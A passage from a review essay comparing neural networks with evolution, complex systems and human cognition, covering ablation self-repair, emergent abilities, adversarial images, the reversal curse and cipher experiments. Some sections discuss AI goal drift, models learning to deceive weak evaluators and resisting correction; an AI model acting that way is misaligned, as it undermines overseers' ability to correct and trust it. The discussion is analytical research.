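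Byrnes agrees with Pope that evolution is a poor guide to how developers will train advanced AI, but he still expects something like a sharp left turn. He thinks open-ended progress requires people to generate and share ideas, select the good ones, and keep building on those. In his view, Pope explains the sharing but neglects the rest. A group of mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper would come out knowing more mathematics, because they can judge which ideas make sense. AI systems had made similar progress mainly where something outside the model checked the answers, such as a chess program or software that verifies proofs.

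In early 2025, Byrnes judged that publicly available models did not yet combine all three ingredients to any significant degree. He warned that this might soon change, so his judgment is not a reliable description of current models. The argument is easier to test than the comparison with evolution. Researchers could measure how much a model improves in a subject where nobody checks its answers, and whether it keeps what it has learned.

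Byrnes replaces evolution with an imaginary designer, Ev, to show that goals can still drift under the lifetime mapping. Ev builds humans 100,000 years ago and gives them innate drives, such as a liking for sweet food and an aversion to pain, so that they will reproduce. She tests them in Africa, where they reproduce successfully, and then leaves. When she returns in 2025, she finds ice cream, contraception and people exploring video game landscapes. Her design has not changed, but humans have created options that she never considered. A developer who chose an AI system's rewards carefully might be surprised in the same way.

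But Ev is absent for 100,000 years, while developers can inspect and supervise their systems and change their training. Byrnes agrees that this difference is important, but doubts that people will be able to follow everything a fast, independent system learns. One reader of his review replied that language models also receive far more detailed guidance than hunger and pain, including philosophy books and court rulings. If progress is gradual, developers can correct each generation of models before building the next. Byrnes answered that the change he fears has not happened yet, so the good behaviour of existing models can't show whether he is right.

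Others question whether humans are an example of failure. According to Byrnes, Jacob Cannell and Katja Grace point out that people still have children, are far from extinct and may one day settle other planets. Byrnes replies that whether Ev is satisfied depends on which goal the storyteller gives her. This is a problem for both sides, because natural selection has no intentions and people can describe the same history as a success or a failure by defining its "goal" differently.

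Pope and Beren Millidge go further and argue that aims may carry over to new situations better than abilities do. People often know what they want long before they know how to get it. Someone who doesn't know how to make a dangerous virus can still object to making one, and could teach an AI system to object too. Byrnes answers that this assumes the system has learned the aim in a form that will last as its understanding changes. Both sides are making claims about trained networks, so evidence about human ancestors can't decide between them.

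### Where the comparison misleads

So far, comparisons with evolution have produced clearer results when used to explain how a network developed than when used to predict its goals. If syntactic attention had been a by-product, suppressing it should not have made BERT worse at grammar, so the experiment could have ruled out one explanation or the other. The arguments about goals and sudden gains have mostly led to further debate. *What role should evolutionary analogies play in understanding AI takeoff speeds?*, a review of the claims about sudden gains, describes many of the analogies as potentially quite weak. Human intelligence evolved once, and nobody can rerun its history with one thing changed. The maze with red doors is more promising, because a researcher can build it and vary the colours, the reward and the length of training.

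Evolution also uses much less information than gradient descent. Gwern compares selection to running a business in which the only feedback is whether it goes bankrupt. The owner makes millions of decisions and can't tell which one was to blame. Natural selection similarly acts on whole organisms, so a useful gene spreads only because, over many lives, survivors carry it more often. Gradient descent calculates a separate correction for every weight at every step. The pace of evolution is therefore a poor guide to how quickly a network can acquire an ability.

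The difference also affects leftovers. A stretch of useless DNA can persist for a very long time if it does the organism little harm. Many developers train networks with weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step unless the training examples push it back. Unused structure may fade from these networks, so researchers could find fewer leftovers in them than biologists find in organisms.

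Finally, a language model learns from text by people who already have goals, whereas natural selection produced minds without any existing ones as a model. In that text, people explain their goals, argue about them and describe how others failed to live up to them. A language model may have learned an unwanted aim from this text, and someone who reasons only from evolution would not look for it there.

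## Complex systems as the reference

Steinhardt gave complex systems far more weight than evolution in his forecasts because they are a much broader class. They include cities, economies and ecosystems, while evolution is a single process with a single history.

A complex adaptive system has many parts that interact, respond to their surroundings and change one another over time. Road traffic is one example. A new highway built to relieve congestion attracts more drivers, which can make congestion worse. A beehive is another example. When the hive gets too hot, each bee responds to the heat around it, and together the bees cool the hive without any bee directing the others.

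### From traffic to neural networks

Steinhardt developed the comparison in 2023, when he argued that traditional engineering methods would not be enough to make neural networks safe. He started from two features of complex adaptive systems. One is emergence, by which he means that the behaviour of the whole can't easily be reduced to that of the parts. The other is feedback, in which the parts continually influence and respond to each other.

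The parts of a complex system organise themselves without a central plan, so several often end up doing similar jobs. Engineers value this redundancy because a spare part keeps a machine running, but it makes a complex system harder to change. For example, diverting traffic from one street may only move it to the streets nearby. Effects are also nonlinear, so a small change can have a large effect. The system may also adapt to an intervention, as when bacteria evolve resistance to a drug. Steinhardt concluded that straightforward attempts to control a neural network would often have unintended consequences.

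His argument depends on neural networks being complex systems. Ladyman and Wiesner's book *What is a Complex System?* gives four conditions that every complex system must meet, and a network in training arguably meets all of them.

| Condition | Network in training |
|---|---|
| Many parts and interactions | The largest networks have up to about a trillion weights |
| No central coordination | Each weight changes in response to the signals on its own connection |
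| Feedback | Signals change the weights, which then change later signals |
| Openness to the outside | Training examples and error signals keep arriving |

The second condition is the least obvious. In the simplest form of gradient descent, the change in one weight is

Δw = −η · a · δ

Here a is the signal sent forward along the connection, δ is the error signal sent back, and η is the learning rate. The calculation uses no information about how the other weights are about to change. But δ sums up the effects of everything later in the network, and developers choose the loss it is computed from, so training has more central control than a beehive does.

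Ladyman and Wiesner also require at least one typical product of complexity, such as robustness to the loss of a few parts. Neural networks are usually robust in this way too. However, the weights stay fixed once training ends, and nothing in the network adapts as drivers do. Training may still have left redundant parts, which researchers can test for directly.

### What happens after ablation

If a network is redundant, removing a part it relies on should do less damage than the part's normal contribution would suggest. In 2022, Wang and colleagues found such a case in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model. The model had to complete sentences like "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to". Three attention heads are mainly responsible for producing "Mary", and eight others act as backups.

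*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) measured how far the model's score for the right name exceeded its score for the wrong one. The margin was normally 2.57, and ablating the three main heads changed it by only 0.28. Ablating the main heads and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found something similar in a larger model with 7 billion weights. They used 1,209 prompts about facts, such as which sport Honus Wagner played. In this kind of model, each layer adds its output to a running total, and the model uses the final total to score every possible next token. This let the researchers calculate how much each layer directly added to the score of the model's preferred answer. They then replaced one attention layer's output with its output from another prompt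 and measured how far the score fell.

The fall was usually smaller than the layer's direct contribution, although it should have been at least as large, since ablation can also disrupt later layers that depend on the ablated one. At the middle layers, where the effect was strongest, changes later in the network made up for about 70% of the lost contribution. Some of this came from a later attention layer that contributed more than before. The rest came from late layers that normally lower the score of the preferred answer but lowered it less after the ablation.

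Wang and colleagues suspected that the backups came from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network so that it learns not to depend on any one part. McGrath and colleagues saw the effect in a model trained without dropout, so dropout isn't necessary for it, though it may have contributed in GPT-2.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated individual heads in several models as they read ordinary text. They define self-repair as

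self-repair = Δlogit − ΔDE

where Δlogit is the change in the correct token's score and ΔDE is the change in the head's direct contribution to it. If a head normally adds 0.5 and removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. It occurred in every family of models they tested, but it was incomplete and varied greatly from one token to the next. Sometimes the model even did better without the head.

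Part of the effect came from how the model scales its activations, not from backups. Before a model calculates its final scores, it divides its activations by a measure of their overall size. Removing a head usually makes the activations smaller, so the model divides by a smaller number and the remaining components have a larger effect on the scores. Rushing and Nanda estimate, very roughly, that this accounts for up to 30% of self-repair.

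### Backups or counterweights

Self-repair makes ablation a misleading measure of importance, as compensation between units does in image networks. A researcher who ablates one head at a time will underestimate a main head, because other heads compensate for its loss, and may overlook a backup head, because removing it from the intact model changes little.

To find backup heads, Gong and colleagues measure the effect of removing each head, both in the intact model and after removing the main heads. The heads whose effect grows most are the likely backups. In GPT-2 small, this method ranked a known backup above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with about 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. When they instead first removed three unrelated heads whose loss did similar damage, the figure fell to about 40%, so the backups respond to the loss of particular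 heads rather than to damage in general.

"Backup" suggests a part that waits until it is needed. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that nothing switches on. They gave four models true and false statements and identified one or two neurons in each that carried about half of the model's verdict. They then varied the signal in these neurons gradually, instead of only removing it, and measured how much other components contributed to the correct verdict. For most components, the contribution E followed a straight line:

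E(λ) = own + γλ

The number λ is 1 when the signal is normal, 0 when it is absent, and −1 when it has the value for the opposite verdict. A component with a negative γ is a counterweight that always opposes the signal. Suppose it contributes 2 on its own and γ is −2. With the signal present, it contributes 2 − 2 = 0 and looks inactive. With the signal absent, it contributes 2 and looks like a backup that has just switched on, although it follows the same rule as before.

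Of 81 components that the signal could reach, 68 had a clear slope, and 52 of those were counterweights. Lines fitted to three values of λ predicted the contributions at values in between, with a typical error of 9% of each component's range. In GPT-2 small, seven of the ten testable heads followed the rule, and all seven were counterweights. This is good evidence against a sudden switch in these components. But the four larger models did only one task, with a one-word answer, and another smooth curve might fit just as well as a line.

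The practical lesson is to vary a signal by known amounts as well as to remove it. In standard ablation, λ takes a different value for each prompt, and the researcher doesn't choose that value. This may be one reason self-repair has looked so erratic.

These experiments support the prediction of redundancy, but they don't show that the comparison with complex systems helped in making it. Steinhardt cited Wang's finding as evidence that networks resemble complex systems, so he already knew of it when he drew the comparison. McGrath and colleagues came across the effect while trying to automate ablation. The mechanism also differs from the one in traffic. Drivers choose a new route because a street has closed, while the later parts of a trained network apply the same weights to a changed input.

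### Sudden abilities and harsh metrics

Complex systems can also change abruptly, as water does when it freezes. In 2022, Wei and colleagues reported that language models gained some abilities in a similar way. They called an ability emergent if small models lacked it, large models had it, and extrapolating from the small models' results could not have predicted it. Their appendix lists 137 examples, according to *Emergence* (2025), a review covering several sciences.

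For example, *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) reports that a model with 6 billion weights got 1% of three-digit addition problems right, one with 13 billion got 8%, and one with 175 billion got 80%. The last model is more than 13 times the size of the second, so these three results can't show how abruptly accuracy rose between those two sizes.

Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that many of the jumps came from the way researchers scored the answers. Suppose an answer has ten tokens and counts as correct only if all ten are right. If the model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others, the whole answer is right with probability p¹⁰. That is 11% when p is 0.8, 35% when p is 0.9, and 90% when p is 0.99. Steady improvement at choosing tokens can therefore produce a sharp rise in the score.

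The same reasoning makes the addition results look less dramatic. Suppose each sum had four digits and the model had the same, independent chance of getting each one right. Scores of 1%, 8% and 80% would then correspond to about 32%, 53% and 95% of digits correct. This is only an illustration, since real answers vary in length and their digits are not independent, but it shows how large a jump an all-or-nothing metric can create. When Schaeffer and colleagues used metrics that gave partial credit, most of the improvement looked smooth.

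They objected to the claim that nobody could have predicted the ability. A researcher who tracked the accuracy of individual tokens might have had some warning. They did not deny that larger models could do things that smaller ones couldn't. The harsh metric may also be the right one for someone who needs a working program, because a single wrong token can stop the program from running.

### Which sharp changes remain

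Some changes are sharp even on continuous metrics. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) reports that Du and colleagues compared models by the loss they had reached in training instead of by size. They found that certain abilities appeared once the loss fell below a tipping point, which remained when they used continuous metrics. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports abrupt changes in several continuous measures at once, including word length and vocabulary. This would be an odd coincidence if the choice of metric alone produced each change. BERT's loss, also a continuous metric, fell steeply when the model acquired syntactic attention.

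*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the insides of networks, concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported jumps but not all. However, much of the evidence for the others comes from single training runs, whereas Wei and colleagues made their claim about models of different sizes. A network may reorganise suddenly during training even if a slightly larger network is not suddenly more capable. Abilities may also depend on other abilities that improve gradually. Lu and colleagues, for instance, attribute supposedly emergent abilities to a combination of memory, knowledge of language and learning from examples in the prompt.

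Krakauer and colleagues argue that a jump in accuracy is neither necessary nor sufficient for emergence. A program may fail until a programmer adds the last missing piece and then work perfectly, but nobody would call that emergence. They ask instead whether the system has reorganised so that a simpler description predicts its behaviour. For example, engineers can predict the flow of water from its pressure and total mass without following each molecule, and this description doesn't require an abrupt change.

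Showing emergence in a language model would therefore require finding a simpler description of this kind inside it. One candidate is OthelloGPT, a small model trained only on sequences of legal moves in the board game Othello. Researchers found that it had formed an internal representation of the board. But a later study described this representation as a large collection of separate rules of thumb, and Krakauer and colleagues see only weak evidence that the model uses it to choose moves.

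They also doubt the comparison with freezing water. A physicist can change the temperature alone, while "scale" covers both the number of weights and the amount of text, which contains much structured knowledge. A model may acquire an ability simply because its training data taught it. They conclude that the evidence for emergence in language models is suggestive but incomplete. The 2026 survey *Agentic Large Language Models* still presents the suddenness of these abilities as contested, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* leaves open which changes in behaviour reflect changes in a model's mechanisms.

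*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends testing a new claim of this kind by first checking whether the jump survives changes of metric, prompt and example group, and then looking for a mechanism. For example, a jump that disappears when researchers give partial credit does not need an explanation from physics.

### Do networks resist control?

Steinhardt's argument about control is harder to test. One reader called it partly circular, because if "complex" means hard to understand, we would already expect complex systems to be hard to control. The objection doesn't apply to Ladyman and Wiesner's definition, which doesn't refer to difficulty. But with that definition, someone has to show that systems that meet its conditions are hard to control. A list of failures can't show this because it leaves out the successes.

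The same reader pointed out that most of the examples involve a single attempt. In one, a central bank lowers interest rates, investors take more risks, and a bubble forms and bursts. But central banks change rates repeatedly and learn something each time about how the economy responds, so feedback can help a controller as well as hinder it.

Training is a successful case of repeated correction, in which gradient descent adjusts billions of interacting weights and reliably lowers the loss. But developers also care about many things the loss doesn't measure. This supports a narrower version of Steinhardt's claim, that controlling one quantity in a network may have unexpected effects on others. It doesn't show that networks resist correction in general.

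Steinhardt argues that emergence makes a system harder to control because nobody can trace a failure to one part. Krakauer and colleagues' account suggests the opposite, since they think emergence provides a simpler description that people can use to predict and control the system without following every part. Both can be right about different systems. A network would become easier to control if researchers found such a description, so the disagreement depends partly on how well they come to understand its internals.

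Steinhardt himself raised another objection, that neurons are not agents. Drivers, firms and animals pursue their own aims and change their behaviour when someone interferes, but a single artificial neuron only combines its inputs. He replied that agency might arise at a level between the neuron and the whole network, and compared this to obsessive-compulsive disorder, in which a compulsion arises within the brain and the person finds reasons to keep giving in to it. He also replied that a deployed model interacts with people, companies and other models, which do adapt. For instance, users look for prompts that get round its safeguards, and if a writing assistant makes one style easier to produce, that style may spread.

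The second reply is stronger because it relies on observable behaviour. But it concerns the society around the network, which is itself a complex adaptive system, so no analogy is needed. The first reply remains a conjecture about networks, since its example comes from a human brain. Steinhardt accepted in 2023 that resistance to change and emergent goals were not yet common in neural networks, though he expected them to become so.

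Researchers could test some of his advice. A low dose of antibiotics can leave behind the bacteria that resist it best. By analogy, he warned against training a model first with evaluators who make many mistakes and later with better ones. The model might learn to fool the weak evaluators and then improve its methods as the evaluators improved, whereas a model that faced good evaluators from the start might never learn to deceive. Researchers could train two copies of a model with the same evaluators in opposite orders, then compare how often each deceives the better evaluators after training. If the order made no difference, the analogy would have failed on this point.

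### A class that fits almost any result

The antibiotics example is useful because it comes from one particular system and leads to a prediction that could be wrong. The general class of complex systems rarely leads to such predictions. When a city closes a street, traffic moves to other streets and most journeys continue. When a power line fails, the extra load can make other lines fail until a whole region loses electricity. Cities and power grids are both complex systems, so a researcher who ablates part of a neural network can use the comparison to explain either a small effect, by redundancy, or a large one, by a chain of failures.

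The same problem arises with abilities. A researcher can compare an ability that appears suddenly to water freezing, and one that develops gradually to a city growing. Steinhardt gave complex systems a high weight in his forecasts because the category is broad, but that breadth also makes them a poor source of tests unless the researcher first chooses a specific system and a specific regularity.

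A narrower definition of complex systems would also help. *Unifying complexity science and machine learning* (Krakauer, 2023) describes how John Holland and Murray Gell-Mann defined complex systems by their schemata, which for Gell-Mann are compressed rules that a system uses to predict the world and act on it. A network that had only memorised its training examples would not count as a complex system under this definition, however many interacting parts it had. Krakauer considers it an open question whether machine learning can discover such rules.

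The experiments on self-repair show how much the choice of reference system matters. In the examples that McGrath and colleagues examined most closely, when a layer was ablated, a single later attention layer took on much more of the work, while the other attention layers hardly changed. Someone who used city traffic as the reference might have expected the work to spread over many layers, as cars spread over the streets around a closed road.

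## Errors that borrowed systems miss, and predicting them from training

People, brains, evolution and complex systems have all suggested hypotheses about neural networks, but mostly about behaviour that somebody had already noticed in them. Jones and Steinhardt called for intrinsic methods for this reason. They make the argument in one sentence, but it has three steps:

1. A reference system suggests only errors that it makes itself.
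2. Models also make errors that no known system makes.
3. A search guided only by reference systems will therefore miss some of the models' errors.

The first premise is a little too strong. Jones and Steinhardt started from people's sensitivity to wording and found that a model copies useless lines of code, which is only loosely similar. A borrowed test can also reveal an error by accident, as when reversing questions about moral dilemmas showed that models favour "no". But researchers can't rely on loose analogies and accidents to find all the other errors.

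*Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) gives another reason to distrust tests designed for people. A test containing only questions that people tend to get wrong may never trigger the mistakes that only a model makes. An experimenter who assumes from the start that the model resembles a person can also treat any failure as a sign that it is just like a less able person.

Nobody can prove the second premise outright, because that would mean comparing a model's error with every system anyone has studied. A critic can also find a similarity between almost any error and some studied system, but a similarity that someone notices only after seeing the error would not have helped anyone find it. A reference system should count as predicting an error only if a person who knew the system well, and had never seen the error, would have thought to test for it. Explanations based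 on a model's training should meet the same standard, because they are just as easy to invent afterwards.

### Small changes to images

In a well-known example of an adversarial image, researchers used a network's weights to calculate a change to a photograph of a panda that was too small for people to see. The network had recognised the panda in the original photograph, but it confidently labelled the changed one a gibbon. Someone who knew only about human vision would have had little reason to try such a small change.

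Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, attribute such errors to patterns in the training images. Some patterns help predict the right label but are so faint that people don't use them, and a tiny change to the image can alter them. Ilyas and colleagues call these non-robust features. Training rewards a classifier for using any pattern that predicts the label, including these.

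To test this, they changed images slightly so that a network mistook each one for another class, then labeled it as that class. A picture that looks like a dog to people might now be labeled "cat". In one version, only the faint patterns matched the labels. A new network trained on these images still classified ordinary images well, so the faint patterns must have carried real information about the classes. When the researchers instead kept only the features that survive small changes, ordinary training produced networks that were much harder to fool.

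Later papers dispute how far this explanation goes. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) points out that some adversarial images exploit blind spots in one network's weights rather than predictive patterns. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions how useful the faint patterns are, arguing that if they were as useful as ordinary image features, networks should be able to learn good general representations of images from them alone.

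The patterns may also be less foreign to people than they seem. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that many of them are closely tied to things people recognise, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. In Zhou and Firestone's *Humans can decipher adversarial images* (2018), people matched a network's labels for noise-like images better than chance, which also suggests some overlap. Participants did better on the last trial than on the first, so people may learn to anticipate the network's answers.

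Zhou and Firestone could not tell beforehand which images people would be able to decipher. Their results weaken the claim that people and networks have nothing in common in how they interpret these images. The results don't show that anyone could have predicted the networks' errors from human vision, because researchers looked for the resemblance only after they had the images.

### Facts that work in one direction

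Someone who learns that Valentina Tereshkova was the first woman in space can also answer the question "Who was the first woman in space?" In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) found that language models often can't do this. A model that learns from training text that A is B may fail when a question mentions B and asks for A.

They invented facts that no model could already know, such as that Uriah Hawthorne composed *Abyssal Melodies*. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on 30 facts that gave the name first and 30 others that gave the description first, with 30 wordings of each fact. They then asked new questions in both directions. The table shows the accuracy of the largest GPT-3 model.

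| Order in training | Question in the same order | Question in the opposite order |
|---|---|---|
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |

The 50% is low partly because the answer had to match exactly, which is harder for a description than for a name. For the facts that gave the name first, the researchers also checked whether the model had learned something its answers didn't reveal, but the correct name was not detectably more probable than a random one.

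Using more facts, other model sizes or a Llama model did not help, and neither did training on some additional facts in both orders. But the models could reverse a fact when the prompt stated it. They could therefore infer "B is A" from "A is B", and the problem was in how they learned facts during training.

Berglund and colleagues found a similar imbalance in GPT-4's knowledge of celebrities. It could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, yielding 1,573 parent-child pairs. When asked about the same parents, GPT-4 named the celebrity child in only 33% of cases, even though one correct answer in ten attempts counted as a success. Fine-tuning may have taught GPT-4 to avoid questions about private individuals, but Llama models without that fine-tuning showed the same imbalance. This evidence is more tentative than the evidence from the experiment with invented facts, because nobody outside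 OpenAI knows which orders of the names appeared in GPT-4's training text.

People also find some things harder in reverse, such as reciting the alphabet. A researcher who began with this effect might have tested whether models have trouble with reversed facts. But the human effect concerns sequences, and it makes recall harder, not impossible. Berglund and colleagues know of no human effect as stark as the one they found in models.

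The training objective explains the error better. When a model trains on "A is B", gradient descent improves its prediction of B after A, but that step doesn't require the model to predict A after B. Berglund and colleagues offer this explanation only as a sketch. They came up with it after two members of the team had discovered the error while working on something else, so it didn't predict the error in advance any more than the comparison with human memory did.

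It did lead to testable predictions that changing the training objective or the order of the training text should change the error. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports that GLM, a model with a different training objective, reached about 80% on a reversal task where Llama scored 0%. A new fine-tuning method then raised Llama's accuracy by about 70 percentage points.

In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) changed the text instead, training models on each text both forwards and backwards while keeping chosen pieces, such as names, in their normal order. With the same amount of computation, these models did far better than standard ones on reversal tasks. The researchers note that adding more text doesn't solve the problem, because a few facts appear very often and most appear rarely. The reversal curse therefore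 seems to result from a particular way of training, and developers can reduce it by training differently.

### Starting from the training objective

The reversal curse shows how a model's training can explain an error that researchers have already found. McCoy and colleagues instead tried to use the training to predict errors before looking for them. They call this the teleological approach, from the Greek word for "goal".

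The approach comes from biology and cognitive science. Clark's nutcracker, for example, is a bird that hides thousands of seeds every year and has to find them months later. A biologist who knew this could predict that it has a good memory for places, and it does perform better on spatial memory tests than the scrub jay, a related bird that depends less on hidden seeds. Although the approach is borrowed, the hypotheses about a language model come from that model's own training, so it is still an intrinsic method.

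For a language model, the researcher considers the training task, the training text and the design of the network. Most of the models' training before 2023 consisted of predicting the next token of text from the internet. McCoy and colleagues used this to make three predictions, which they expected to hold even for tasks with a single correct answer:

- **Rare tasks are harder than common ones of the same complexity.** The model has seen fewer examples of them.
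- **Unlikely answers are harder to produce than likely ones.** When the model is unsure, it will tend to choose the more likely text.
- **Unlikely inputs are sometimes harder to process, but the effect is smaller.** The model has had less practice with them, but it doesn't have to choose them over more likely text.

The second prediction follows from Bayes' rule, which relates the probability of an output to how well it fits the input and how likely it was to begin with:

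P(output | input) ∝ P(input | output) × P(output)

Suppose a model has to decode a message that ends with "owl", in a sentence where "own" would be 100 times as likely. A perfect decoder gives "own" a fit of zero, so the greater likelihood of "own" makes no difference. An imperfect decoder might give "owl" a fit of 0.9 and "own" a fit of 0.05. Multiplying by the relative likelihoods gives 0.9 for "owl" and 5 for "own", so the model prefers the wrong word by more than five to one.

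McCoy and colleagues expect a language model to behave like a system that performs this calculation, but they do not claim that the model performs it. The calculation also suggests when the error should shrink. If the decoder gave "own" a fit of only 0.001, the score for "own" would fall to 0.1 and the model would choose "owl".

### The cipher experiments

A shift cipher replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. With a shift of 1, "cat" becomes "dbu". People on internet forums often use a shift of 13, called rot-13, to hide spoilers.

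McCoy and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to decode three sets of rot-13 messages. The first set contained ordinary sentences from a news service. For the second, the researchers replaced some words with grammatical but unlikely ones, and for the third, they shuffled the words of those altered sentences to make them even less likely. They used the older GPT-2 to check how probable the sentences were. The decoding rule was the same for every set, but GPT-4 decoded 51% of the ordinary sentences correctly and only 13% of the shuffled ones.

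A second experiment tested a prediction about which wrong answers the models would give. The researchers changed one word in each ordinary sentence to a similar but unlikely one, as in "Are they now building a bridge of their owl?" Both models wrote the ordinary sentence more often than the correct, altered one. This result is much more specific evidence than the fall in accuracy.

People might make this mistake too. McCoy and colleagues cite an experiment in which people often read "The mother gave the candle the daughter" to mean that the mother gave the candle to the daughter. They did not test people on their ciphers, so they can't say whether the error is unique to models. They recommend first finding out what a model does, then asking which parts of its behaviour are human-like.

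The predictions about rare tasks also held. The table shows some of GPT-4's results.

| Task | Common version | Accuracy | Rare version | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decode a shift cipher | Shift of 3 | 76% | Shift of 2 | 2% |
| Form an acronym | First letters | 76% | Second letters | 3% |
| Sort words | Alphabetical order | 80% | Reverse alphabetical order | 32% |
| Calculate a formula | Multiply by 9/5 and add 32 | 33% | Multiply by 7/5 and add 31 | 0% |

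The first formula converts Celsius to Fahrenheit, so the internet contains many examples of it. The ciphers are the clearest comparison, because a shift of 2 requires no more work than a shift of 3. Sorting in reverse alphabetical order might simply be harder, but GPT-4 sorted numbers almost equally well in ascending and descending order (82% and 80%), and online text mentions those two orders about equally often.

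Frequency also predicted counting errors better than size did. When GPT-4 counted the words in a list, its accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.84 with how often the correct number appeared in internet text, and 0.70 with how large the number was. GPT-4 did better with 100 words than with 83, which a researcher who assumed that longer lists are always harder would not have expected.

The evidence for the third prediction was weaker. When GPT-4 encoded sentences in rot-13, its accuracy was 21% for likely inputs and 11% for unlikely ones, but GPT-3.5 showed no significant effect. McCoy and colleagues had predicted only that such effects would sometimes occur, so this result is weak evidence for or against their prediction.

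Some errors fitted the explanation, though the researchers had not predicted them. With a shift of 10, GPT-4 sometimes wrote a famous quotation with no visible connection to the message, such as the opening of Hamlet's "To be or not to be" speech. Other errors did not fit. When decoding messages with a shift of 2, GPT-4 sometimes introduced words about codes, such as "decryption" where the answer was "decision". "Decryption" is the less common word, so it probably came from the instructions, which mentioned ciphers. Analysing the training objective had not led the researchers to look for this.

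### Models trained to reason

Later models were a harder test of the method because developers no longer trained them only to predict text. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) tested OpenAI's reasoning model o1-preview in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning, does it still show embers of autoregression?* If o1-preview's errors came from next-token prediction, they might become less common but should not disappear, since its training probably still included a lot of ordinary text.

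The model was much better overall, but its accuracy on shift ciphers still ranged from 47% for the least likely answers to 92% for the most likely. It also wrote more reasoning tokens for the unlikely answers on all four tasks in this test. The researchers could therefore use token counts as a second measure of difficulty when accuracy was too high to show a difference.

The effect of task rarity nearly vanished on the original questions. To find out whether those questions had become too easy, the researchers made two of the tasks harder. When every word in a list began with the letter i, the model was better at sorting the list into alphabetical order than into reverse alphabetical order. It was also better at decoding a shift cipher with a shift of 13 than one with a shift of 12, but only when the answers were fairly unlikely. On acronyms, it scored 100% with first letters and 99.9% with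 second letters, but used far more tokens for the latter. Three of the five tasks showed almost no difference in token use, so the effect was still present but much less general than in earlier models.

The model dates from September 2024, so its scores don't show what current models can do. *Strategy-Induct* (2026) includes results for some newer reasoning models, such as o3-mini. It describes a method for writing better task instructions. On shift ciphers, the method helped most with the less common shifts, perhaps because the instructions explained how to continue from the end of the alphabet to the beginning. If so, the models struggled partly because their procedure lacked a step that the right prompt can supply. With a shift of 10, however, the method improved Llama 3.1 405B but made GPT-4o worse.

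Cheng, Griffiths and Snell (2026), in *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions*, measured a preference for certain shifts more directly. They gave small Gemma 3 and Llama 3.2 models random strings of letters and asked which shift had produced them. For each string i, they compared the probabilities that a model gave to the possible shifts, using the equation

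yᵢ = u + δᵢ + ηᵢ

Here yᵢ is the model's preference among the shifts on a logarithmic scale, u is the part of that preference that is the same for every string, δᵢ is the evidence in string i, and ηᵢ is random variation. A random string contains no evidence for any shift, so δᵢ is zero and the average of many answers estimates u. All three models clearly favoured some shifts over others.

Each model had its own pattern of preferences, which shows a limit of predicting them from the training objective. A researcher who knows only that all three models learned to predict text can expect each to have some preference, but cannot tell which shifts it will favour. To find out, the researcher would need to know more about the training data or measure the preferences, as Cheng and colleagues did.

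### What this method can and cannot predict

Analysing the training objective can lead researchers to tests they would not get from human psychology or an ordinary benchmark. McCoy and colleagues note that someone testing a cipher program would normally encode a sample of real sentences. Few of those sentences would be unlikely ones, so the program could pass despite the weakness they found with unlikely sentences. The analysis also requires no access to the model's weights or outputs, and it can cover many tasks, whereas a borrowed human bias usually applies to fewer situations.

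But predictions from training are often less specific than those from a good reference system. Knowing that unlikely answers are harder isn't enough to predict which harmful mistake a coding model will make. Jones and Steinhardt got the idea of checking whether Codex would look for only one package before deleting a file from attribute substitution, the human habit of answering an easier question. Someone who knew only that Codex predicts likely code might have found that error eventually, but would have had to decide which shortcuts were likely.

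The predictions can also be hard to refute. McCoy and colleagues claim only that some tasks are harder than others, so they don't count equally high scores on two tasks as evidence against this claim. This is reasonable when a test is too easy, but a defender could keep searching for harder tests until a difference appeared. It would be fairer to choose the harder tests in advance, and to count the prediction as wrong if the model makes many errors on them but no more when the correct answer is unlikely than when it is likely.

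Even a short stage of later training can introduce errors that an analysis of next-token prediction alone would miss. In the Llama comparison, the bias towards "no" appeared only in the chatbot version. McCoy and colleagues first analysed only next-token prediction, conjecturing that it would matter most because it takes up much more of the training than fine-tuning does. After testing o1-preview, they concluded that a complete analysis has to include every kind of optimisation a developer applies. For a current model, this could mean analysing human ratings, automatic checks of answers and rewards for completing long tasks, some of which may encourage conflicting behaviour.

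Researchers outside the company usually don't know these details, or what text the model learned from. McCoy and colleagues had to use C4, a public collection of web pages, to estimate how common each task was in the training text. In C4, rot-13 is by far the most common shift cipher, yet GPT-4 did better with shifts of 1 and 3. They suggest that OpenAI's training text may have contained a different mix of documents, with more explanations of ciphers and fewer forum posts, but they could not check this.

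Asking GPT-4 which questions were difficult did not reveal where it would fail. After it answered 15 questions about counting, moving words and decoding ciphers incorrectly, the researchers asked it to rate the difficulty of each from 1 to 10, and it rated every one a 1.

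## Finding error patterns in a model's own outputs and internals

A researcher with no reference system in mind and no prediction from the training objective can still collect a model's mistakes and look for patterns in them. The procedure has five steps.

1. Collect failures. Something other than the model under study should decide which outputs are wrong, such as test cases for a program or an expert's answer key.

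2. Describe them. The researcher groups similar failures, or gives a language model a sample of failures and successes and asks how they differ.

3. Test each description on outputs that played no part in writing it. Someone who doesn't know which outputs are wrong marks the ones that fit the description, and the researcher compares error rates.

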